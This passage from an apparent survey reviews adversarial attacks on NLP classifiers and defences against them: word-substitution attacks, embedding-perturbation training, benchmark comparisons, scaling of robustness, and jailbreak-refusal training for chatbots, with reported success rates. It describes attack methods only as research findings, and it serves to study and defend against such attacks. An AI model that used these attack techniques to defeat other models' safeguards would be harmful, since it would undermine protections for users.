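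BoolQ had the largest drop, probably because an answer can depend on a single detail. Ivgi and Berant found an example in TextFooler's looser attack space. The original passage said a Chevrolet truck was "not available as a GMC", which answered whether a GMC version exists. The attack changed "available" to "affordable", so the passage no longer settled the question. Their stricter filters did not eliminate such errors, but wrong labels can explain only a small part of the model's failures. The students' accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on BFF's edits, while the ordinarily trained RoBERTa's fell from 84.5% to 50.0% under attack.

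### A2T with substitutes from a language model

Yoo and Qi compared A2T with A2T-MLM, a version in which BERT proposes the substitutes by filling in a masked word. A2T-MLM keeps A2T's other constraints but does not require a minimum similarity between a word and its substitute. The table gives BERT's accuracy on unedited texts, first from the dataset it was trained on and then from a different one.

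| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → IMDB | 94.0% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| IMDB → Yelp | 92.1% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| MR → MR | 85.4% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| MR → Yelp | 90.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.3% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| SNLI → SNLI | 90.3% | 90.2% | 87.9% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.3% | 73.8% | 70.9% |

Yoo and Qi suggest that A2T-MLM produces "false positive adversarial examples" because BERT's substitutes, like those in BAE, can fit the context but reverse the meaning. If a model learns from the resulting wrong labels, it should do worse on texts from other sources. Training with A2T-MLM lowered this cross-domain accuracy in seven of eight cases across BERT and RoBERTa. The exception was RoBERTa trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, where accuracy rose from 94.1% to 94.5%.

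These figures fit the explanation but do not prove it, since unnatural training texts could have the same effect. A2T also lost two points from MR to Yelp, so BERT's substitutes may not explain all of that drop. Yoo and Qi did not ask people to check the labels. The best independent evidence is from Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose participants correctly labelled only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and the same share from CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model.

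Selection also seems to matter. BERT kept its accuracy of 90.2% on SNLI and 73.3% on MNLI when trained with the SSMBA baseline, which uses a language model but no attack.

### Label checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find many wrong labels, especially in short texts. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checked examples from five word-substitution attacks that use only the model's predicted label, not its confidence. GPT-4o gave the original label to between 61% and 66% of the attacked short film reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unedited ones. For the longer Yelp reviews, it gave the original label to between 92% and 95% of the attacked reviews and 98.4% of the unedited ones.

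A language model is an imperfect judge here, because the same kind of attack can fool it. Guo and colleagues succeeded on 71.7% of short reviews when they attacked a version of GPT-4o. But ten human volunteers gave similar results, correctly labelling between 63% and 70% of the attacked short reviews. On IMDB, they correctly labelled 87% to 91% of the attacked reviews for four of the attacks and 64% for the fifth. IMDB reviews are longer, so they have more unedited words that show the sentiment. The attacks also changed a smaller share of their words. LBA, for instance, changed 4% of the words on IMDB and 12% on the short reviews.

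*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a worse result for an attack that takes substitute words from a masked language model. Human evaluators found that 7% of its examples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Almost all of the examples were generated against an adversarially trained RoBERTa. If a model resists most edits that preserve meaning, the attack may succeed mainly with edits that don't, but the evaluation had no ordinarily trained model for comparison.

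Labels more often stay correct when an attack adds misleading material instead of replacing words. *S1-Evo* (2026) used three language models to check 400 successful attacks of this kind, and on average they rated the original label as still correct in 96.75% of cases.

### How wrong labels distort robustness figures

Loose filters inflate attack success rates. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to existing attacks on the same BERT news classifier, PWWS's success rate fell from 65.0% to 16.4% and BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%.

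Loose filters can make a more robust model look less robust. A2T succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT on all four datasets, but A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa, for example on 81.5% of IMDB reviews compared with 76.6% for BERT. Yoo and Qi suggest that when an attack changes the correct label, RoBERTa more often predicts the new label, and that the attack counts these correct predictions as errors.

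Strict filters, by contrast, exclude some valid examples. TFAdjusted fails on about 89% of short film reviews, but this shows only that BERT resists the few edits that the filters allow. BERT may still fail on acceptable synonyms that the thresholds exclude, or on other valid paraphrases.

Wrong labels can also make adversarial training look more effective than it is. Training BERT on A2T-MLM's examples reduced that attack's success rate on SNLI from 77.9% to 37.1%. Some of that drop may come from pairs where the edit changed the correct answer but the model had learnt to keep the old one.

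## Perturbing word embeddings instead of words

When an attack replaces a word, the text's meaning can change, which can make the training example's label wrong. Another kind of adversarial training keeps the words unchanged and slightly shifts their embeddings. It needs no list of synonyms and no search through candidate texts. Developers first applied these continuous perturbations to classifiers and later to generative language models.

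### From one gradient step to FreeLB

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea over from image recognition. Their method joins the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector, then moves this vector a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

r = ε × ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Here r is the perturbation, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and ‖∇L‖ is its length. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps only its direction, so r always has length ε. The model trains on the sum of the losses at the original and perturbed embeddings. The model could make the perturbation harmless by learning very long embedding vectors, so the method rescales the embeddings to a fixed spread.

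Miyato and his co-authors intended this method to classify ordinary text better by making the model's output change more smoothly, not to defend against attacks. The shifted vectors match no real words, so an attacker who can only submit text presumably cannot feed them to the model. On IMDB, the method lowered an LSTM's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random shifts lowered it only to 7.20%, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss.

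The training also rearranged the embeddings. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words fit the same grammatical positions. After adversarial training, it was the 19th-nearest.

A later method, from *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), steers each shift towards neighbouring words. This made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary text, with an error rate on IMDB of 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for a reimplementation of the original method.

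Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, replaced the single step with several. The goal is the min-max problem from the first section, with a ball of radius ε in place of the attack space:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

X is the sequence of embeddings for the text x, and δ is the perturbation. Because the ball is continuous, the procedure can climb towards the maximum with gradient steps:

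δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + α × g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ ]

Here g(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss at the current point, α is the step length, and Π is projection, which pulls any point outside the ball back to its surface. Suppose a text has one two-number embedding, the gradient is (3, 4), α is 0.1, and ε is 0.25. The gradient's length is 5, so the first step moves δ from (0, 0) to (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient keeps its direction, the third step reaches (0.18, 0.24), which is 0.3 from the start, so the projection shortens it to (0.15, 0.20).

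This procedure is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. With K steps, it needs K forward and backward passes through the model for every batch, while ordinary training needs one. FreeLB gets more out of each pass:

1. It looks up the text's embeddings and adds a small random perturbation.
2. It computes the loss and runs one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the perturbation and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient for the model's parameters.
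3. It stores the parameter gradient, moves the perturbation one step and projects it back into the ball if necessary.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, it averages the stored gradients and updates the parameters once.

Standard PGD training uses only the final point to update the model. FreeLB trains on K points along the path, as if the batch were K times as large. (The name is short for "free large-batch".)

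Zhu and colleagues took two or three steps per batch on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The method therefore needs far less computation than a discrete attack, which may run the model hundreds of times on a single text. Ivgi and Berant found that FreeLB took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2 and IMDB, and 3.9 times as long on BoolQ.

Like the earlier work, FreeLB aimed to improve performance on ordinary text. It raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. The paper's robustness test measured how far the loss could rise within a small ball around each text's embeddings, which does not show how the model would respond to replacing a word with a synonym.

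### What a small ball leaves out

A model's vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so nearly every point in the ball lies between words. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only write text, because the embedding attacker can reach points that no text produces. This is true only if the ball also contains the edited texts that the other attacker could write, and a synonym may lie well outside it.

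A word substitution attack moves a few embeddings a long way, while a continuous perturbation can move all of them a little. FreeLB's radius ε limits the perturbation of the whole text, so an evenly spread perturbation moves each token less in a longer text. With ε = 0.6, the value used for SST-2, it can move each token of a nine-token sentence by 0.6/√9 = 0.2, but each token of a 225-token review by only 0.6/√225 = 0.04.

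Small shifts have the advantage of being unlikely to change the correct label. Zhu and colleagues chose to perturb embeddings partly because they saw no reliable way to confirm, without asking people, that replacing a word preserves the label.

### Training on blends of synonyms

Two methods combine a synonym list with gradient steps. They train on weighted blends of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms:

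v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The set of all such blends is the convex hull of the synonyms. For three words, it is a triangle with a word at each corner. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) argues for this shape because it is the smallest convex region containing every permitted substitute. A ball may miss some substitutes or include a lot of irrelevant space. Jia and colleagues' certified training uses a box around the synonyms, and the unneeded part of a box grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

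The method, called ASCC, uses gradients to find the blend that raises the loss most. It adjusts one unrestricted number for each synonym, then converts them into weights that are positive and add up to 1. The blend is therefore always inside the hull, so no projection is needed.

Most blends still match no word, so ASCC penalises weights that are spread over several synonyms. The penalty is the entropy of the weights:

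H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + wₜ ln wₜ)

The entropy H is 1.10 for three synonyms with equal weights, 0.64 for weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 for a single real word. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack was 75.7% with the penalty and 61.6% without it. Training on points closer to real words evidently prepared the model better for attacks that use real words.

Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with other methods on an LSTM for IMDB reviews. The attacks used the same synonym list as the defences that needed one.

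| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Perturbations in a ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Certified, with a box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Real substitutes chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The fourth row shows a discrete method, a word-level version of HotFlip. It did far better than the ball and came within 6.5 points of ASCC under the genetic attack. Most of ASCC's lead over the ball may therefore come from training on the attacker's synonyms, and a smaller part from the blending. With a convolutional network, though, the discrete method reached only 51.2% under the genetic attack, while ASCC reached 78.2%.

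Part of ASCC's protection comes from the embeddings it learns. When Dong and colleagues froze these embeddings and trained a new LSTM on them normally, the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for standard embeddings. On BERT, the full method raised accuracy under that attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but it lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%, a loss developers would rarely accept.

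*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents the other method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE). DNE blends the embeddings of synonyms using random weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them add up to 1. One setting determines whether the blends tend to fall near single words or near the average of all the synonyms. DNE then takes gradient steps from the random starting point and trains on every point it passes.

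DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms in the hull. If an attacker has already replaced "film" with "movie", the hull centred on "movie" may overlap little with the one around "film". Training on the wider hull covers both hulls. To classify a text, the trained model draws several random blends of it and combines the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

On IMDB, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.0% to 77.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.2%. Training on discrete adversarial examples gave 32.0% accuracy under the same attack. DNE's advantage varied greatly with the model. For a simple network that averages word embeddings, both methods reached 77.2%. For BERT on SNLI, DNE reached 61.6% and discrete training 58.2%.

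Zhou and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. In that test, the full method had an accuracy of 75.4% under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell by 45.0 points when they left out the synonyms of synonyms, by 34.6 points when they left out the gradient steps, and by 9.4 points when they did not combine several predictions.

### The TextDefender benchmark

In these experiments, ASCC and DNE trained on synonyms from the same source as the attacker's, an advantage that a real defender would seldom have. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues removed it. Their benchmark, TextDefender, compares eleven defences for BERT on two datasets, AG News (news items in four categories) and IMDB, under three greedy attacks. It gives every attacker the same limits:

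- The original and edited texts must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% of those in a film review, or about 13 and 20 words for texts of average length.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

The researchers chose the limit of 50 substitutes because raising it hardly reduced BERT's accuracy any further. They took the attackers' synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and the defenders' from ordinary GloVe embeddings. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list includes 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

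The defences PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT perturb embeddings within a bounded ball, and FreeLB++ removes the bound. SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered versions of a text and combine the outputs. SAFER alters the text by substituting random synonyms, and RanMASK does so by hiding random words. The tables show accuracy on clean text and under each attack, starting with AG News.

| Defence, AG News | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
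|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Discrete augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
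| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

| Defence, IMDB | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Discrete augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
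| TA-VAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Each result under attack comes from 1,000 texts, so a gap of two or three points between two defences could easily be chance. The larger gaps show that the ranking depends on the dataset. On AG News, discrete augmentation beat FreeLB by 7.0 points under TextFooler and 10.4 under TextBugger. On IMDB, FreeLB beat discrete augmentation under all three attacks, by 6.8 to 14.3 points.

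Discrete augmentation also has an advantage over the embedding methods, because the attack that generates its training examples may resemble the ones used in the test. FreeLB trains without any information about how an attacker would choose words.

The way a defence combines its outputs can inflate its score. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% with averaged outputs, which the tables use, but 78.6% with a majority vote among the altered versions. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to the attack's search method. Greedy attacks look for substitutions that lower the model's confidence, but a vote among nearly identical versions is often unanimous, so most single substitutions leave it unchanged. The attack then has nothing to guide its search, even if adversarial examples still exist close to the original text.

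### FreeLB++ and the size of the perturbation

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the projection. The perturbation can then grow with every step, and its length after t steps is at most

‖δₜ‖ ≤ t × α

plus the length of the random start, if there is one. The number of steps therefore does the work that ε did before. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Under TextFooler, this raised accuracy from FreeLB's 31.6% to 51.5% on AG News and from 29.4% to 45.3% on IMDB, with no loss of clean accuracy.

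They also varied the radius directly on AG News. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Radius ε | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A radius of 1 gave exactly the same results as no limit, presumably because the steps never moved the perturbation that far. With PGD, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler. This supports the objection that a very small ball excludes the changes a word substitution makes.

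The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original FreeLB. Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical radius, citing the FreeLB paper, but in that paper Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 on only one of the nine GLUE tasks and values between 0.15 and 0.6 on the other eight. A radius in that range would probably have given FreeLB a better result on AG News.

Larger perturbations stop helping at some point. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit, then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples eventually become too unlike the original texts to be useful.

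The extra steps also slow training. Each step needs its own pass through the model, so 30 steps should take very roughly 30 times as long as ordinary training, and 10 steps about 10 times as long. Both are well below the 58 times that Ivgi and Berant measured for online TextFooler on IMDB.

Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ had an accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for FreeLB and 49.5% for RanMASK. The gap to FreeLB is small enough to be chance, but FreeLB++ had clearly lost the large advantage it held under the other two attacks. One possible reason is that BERT-Attack picks words that fit the context, which need not be close to the original word in embedding space. Another is that some of its substitutions change the correct label, so a model that responds to the new meaning is counted as fooled. Neither explains why FreeLB++ still had the highest accuracy under BERT-Attack on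 IMDB.

### What the attacker's synonyms are worth

Li and colleagues then repeated the test on AG News with three of the defences using the same synonym list as the attackers. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | With a separate list | With the attackers' list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 14.8 points |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 16.2 points |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 10.8 points |

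For DNE and ASCC, the shared list improved robustness more than the rest of the defence. With a separate list, they improved on undefended BERT by only about nine points. Clean accuracy fell by just 0.5 to 0.9 points when the lists matched.

This explains some of the gap between ASCC's 79.0% on IMDB in its original paper and its 19.4% in TextDefender. The two tests also differed in the model, the attack and the number of substitutes per word. Even with the attackers' list, none of the three defences reached the 51.5% that FreeLB++ achieved without one.

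### Text length and fresh attacks

Ivgi and Berant included FreeLB in their comparison of online and offline training, and their results agree with TextDefender's. The table compares FreeLB with training on discrete examples generated once, before retraining. Ivgi and Berant generated these examples with BFF, their best-first search. The other two rows give accuracy under TextFooler.

| Dataset and study | Words per text | Ordinary training | FreeLB | Offline discrete examples |
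|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Ivgi and Berant | 9 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| AG News, Li and colleagues | 44 | 19.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| BoolQ, Ivgi and Berant | 98 | 50.0% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| IMDB, Li and colleagues | 208 | 10.3% | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| IMDB, Ivgi and Berant | 242 | 41.2% | 62.5% | 54.3% |

FreeLB did worse on the three datasets with shorter texts and better in both comparisons on IMDB. Text length could be the reason, since one attacked version of a long review covers only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks on it. But IMDB is the only dataset here with long texts, so something else about it might be responsible.

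It also matters when the adversarial examples are generated. FreeLB computes new perturbations for every batch, so it always trains against the current model, while offline examples target an old one. When Ivgi and Berant generated the discrete examples online too, discrete training beat FreeLB on all three of their datasets. On IMDB, online TextFooler reached 67.4% and online BFF 78.9%, compared with FreeLB's 62.5%. On BoolQ, TextFooler beat FreeLB by 9.5 points and BFF beat it by 12.9.

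That advantage required far more training time on IMDB, where online BFF took about 150 times as long as FreeLB. On the short sentences of SST-2, even adding one version of each sentence with random substitutions gave 83.5%, compared with 82.1% for FreeLB, in about the same time.

Ivgi and Berant's test favoured the discrete methods in one respect, because they trained on the same filtered synonyms that the test attacks used, while FreeLB had no access to them. In TextDefender, knowing the attacker's synonyms made a difference of 11 to 16 points under TextFooler. FreeLB trailed online TextFooler by only 4.9 points on IMDB, so it might have come out ahead if online TextFooler had trained on a different synonym list from the attacks. Online BFF's 16.4-point lead over FreeLB is harder to explain this way.

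Perturbation size also makes the comparison uncertain, because Ivgi and Berant tested FreeLB but not FreeLB++, and TextDefender includes no online discrete training. In TextDefender, a larger perturbation raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB by 15.9 points. A similar gain in Ivgi and Berant's setting would bring FreeLB to about the level of online BFF, probably with a fraction of the training time. Settling the question would require comparing the two methods under the same attacks and with a separate synonym list.

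### Limiting sensitivity without adversarial examples

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, protect a model against shifts in its embeddings without generating any perturbed examples. Their growth bound matrix, M, has an entry for each pair of an input number j and an output number i. The entry is an upper limit on how steeply that output can change with that input. For any shift δ, the change in output i is therefore at most

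Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|

If an output has limits of 2 and 0.5 for two inputs, and the inputs shift by 0.1 and 0.2, the output can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries of M, which makes the model less sensitive overall. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB reviews, an epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for certified training.

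Bouri and Saoud compared this method with ASCC and with the discrete training of Wang and colleagues, which uses fast gradient projection. The table shows accuracy under the PWWS attack on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten categories.

| Training method | IMDB, convolutional | IMDB, LSTM | Yahoo!, convolutional | Yahoo!, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 0.2% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
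| Discrete, fast gradient projection | 63.6% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| ASCC | 74.0% | 74.2% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
| Growth bound matrix | 76.3% | 76.8% | 66.2% | 67.0% |

Whether the discrete method or ASCC did better again depended on the dataset. With a convolutional network, ASCC was ten points better on IMDB, and the discrete method was four points better on Yahoo! Answers. The growth bound matrix was best in all four cases, and its clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training.

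The paper describes its results as certified robustness, but the accuracy figures come from running attacks. The 84.3% on IMDB that the introduction presents as certified matches the accuracy under a PSO attack in the results. A stronger attack could lower that figure, which would be impossible if it were truly certified.

For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the reported accuracy is 90.6%, 1.5 points below clean accuracy. Of the eleven other defences tested, Text-CRS, a certified method that combines predictions on randomised texts, reaches 84.4%, and FreeLB++ reaches 45.3%. The tests leave out plain discrete augmentation, so they add little to the comparison between discrete and continuous training on BERT.

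The figures for the older defences also need care. Most of them match the TextDefender results from 2021, including the 10.3% for undefended BERT, so Bouri and Saoud apparently reused them instead of rerunning the defences. TextDefender allowed the attack to change 10% of the words, whereas the growth bound model was tested against TextFooler with its default settings, on 500 reviews. For SAFER, the new table gives 9.5%, while TextDefender gives 39.5%, which shows how much a defence's score can depend on the test.

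TextFooler's default settings don't cap the share of words it may change, so the different limits should have made the test harder for the new method. The model, an LSTM that took BERT's outputs as its embeddings, was also different, and the bounds covered the LSTM but not BERT. Bouri and Saoud also applied their method to S4, another type of sequence network, which had 52.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler.

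A model trained to be insensitive might resist greedy attacks for the same reason SAFER's majority vote does. If single substitutions barely change the model's confidence, TextFooler cannot identify which words to replace first. An attack that tries many combinations of substitutions without relying on small drops in confidence would show how much of the 90.6% remains.

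## Discrete and continuous training in larger language models

BERT, the model in most of the experiments so far, has about 110 million parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to see how model size affects the benefits and drawbacks. They built most of the classifiers from Pythia, a family of open language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

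Their attacks append a short string of tokens to the text, ten in the main attack. They search for a string that makes the classifier err, using gradients to suggest changes and running the model to choose among them. The string usually looks like gibberish. Because the original text stays intact, the correct label rarely changes, which avoids most of the labelling problems that word substitution causes.

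The classifiers had six tasks. They detected spam, classified IMDB reviews, judged which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, and judged which of two was more harmless. In the other two tasks, which were artificial, they checked whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer.

### Two hundred new examples a round

The procedure starts from a classifier that has already learned its task from 20,000 clean texts. Each round has four steps:

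1. Attack 200 clean texts, using the current model as the target.
2. Add the results to a pool that keeps the attacked texts from all earlier rounds.
3. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean data, with at most 800 from the pool.
4. Train the model on these 1,000 texts.

The training uses online augmentation and keeps attacked texts from earlier rounds in a pool. The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones, and each round from the fourth on uses 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the sampling favours recent texts and those with a high loss.

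A2T's attack kept the same strength throughout training, whereas Howe and colleagues increase the number of search steps, k, as training goes on:

k = 8 + 56 × r/R

Here r is the current round and R is the total number of rounds. In a run of eight rounds, the attack takes 36 steps in round 4 and 64 in round 8.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the success rate of new attacks from above 90% to below 20%. The test attack took 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack in training. Further rounds reduced the success rate to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose.

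Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked texts, the same number that Alzantot and colleagues used in 2018 without gaining any robustness to new attacks. They had attacked a single old model, but they also used a different attack and a much weaker network, so the timing of the attacks may explain only part of the difference in results.

### Fewer examples, more compute

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia classifier and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task.

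Adversarial training helped at every size, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations in training is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations and the backward pass for four. By this estimate, each token costs the largest classifier about 1,500 times as much as the smallest, and the saving in rounds was far too small to make up for that.

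Adversarial training requires little compute compared with pretraining, the initial training on general text. Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models on spam after adversarial training that used 0.001% of their pretraining compute, equivalent to adding 3 million tokens to the original 300 billion. The success rate of one attack fell from half to less than 10%. Ivgi and Berant's much larger multiples are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which uses a tiny part of the compute needed to build a large model.

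### Why a slope below 1 favours the attacker

An attacker can spend more too. In these experiments, success rates rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore plotted how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

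A = c × Dˢ

where A is the attacker's compute, D here is the defender's, and c is a constant. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double A whenever the defender doubles D. Every curve had a slope below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training compute would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much, and a hundredfold increase would force only a tenfold one.

The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, but it doesn't show which side uses more in total. The defender's figure covers all of adversarial training, which happens once, while the attacker's covers an attack on a single text and applies again for each new text.

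For larger models, the curves moved up and to the left, so an attacker needed more compute for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues forecast that if this continues as models and adversarial training grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. They projected this from classifiers of at most 11.6 billion parameters, and a better attack could move the curves back. A defence that needs less compute could move them further in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues note that perturbing a model's internal vectors finds adversarial examples more efficiently than searching for tokens, which might improve the slope for the defender.

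### Training a chatbot to refuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that alters such a request until the model complies. Because a chatbot writes free text instead of predicting a fixed label, adversarial training uses the refusal in place of the correct label.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) developed an early method of this kind, R2D2, alongside their benchmark *HarmBench*. Its loss has three parts:

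−log p(refusal | x′) − log(1 − p(harmful answer | x′)) − log p(good answer | u)

Here x′ is an attacked harmful request, u is an ordinary request, and p(a | b) is the probability that the model gives answer a to input b. The first two terms push the model towards refusing and away from complying, and the third keeps it useful. R2D2 finds x′ by searching for tokens, which is slow.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search for attack texts. It shifts the embeddings of a harmful request by gradient steps, as FreeLB does, and trains the model to refuse the shifted version. Unlike FreeLB, it limits each token's shift separately, so the limit per token is the same for long and short requests. MixAT (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) trains on both attacked texts and shifted embeddings.

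The wrong-label problem is milder in this setting. If an edit changes what a request means but the model still produces a harmful answer, refusing is still correct. The risk here is that the model learns to refuse harmless requests or answer them badly.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) measured the benefit and the damage on six chat models. The table gives attack success rates for a token search and for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred the chat model's answers to those of an older reference model, so higher is better.

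| Model | Token search, before → after | Rewriting, before → after | Win rate, before → after | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% | 16 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% | 16 minutes |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% | 16 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% | 15 minutes |
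| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% | 13 minutes |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% | 6 minutes |

The success rate of the study's six attacks fell in 35 of 36 cases, but the models became much less useful, Mistral severely so. By contrast, classifiers trained with perturbations within a small ball had seldom lost more than a point or two of clean accuracy.

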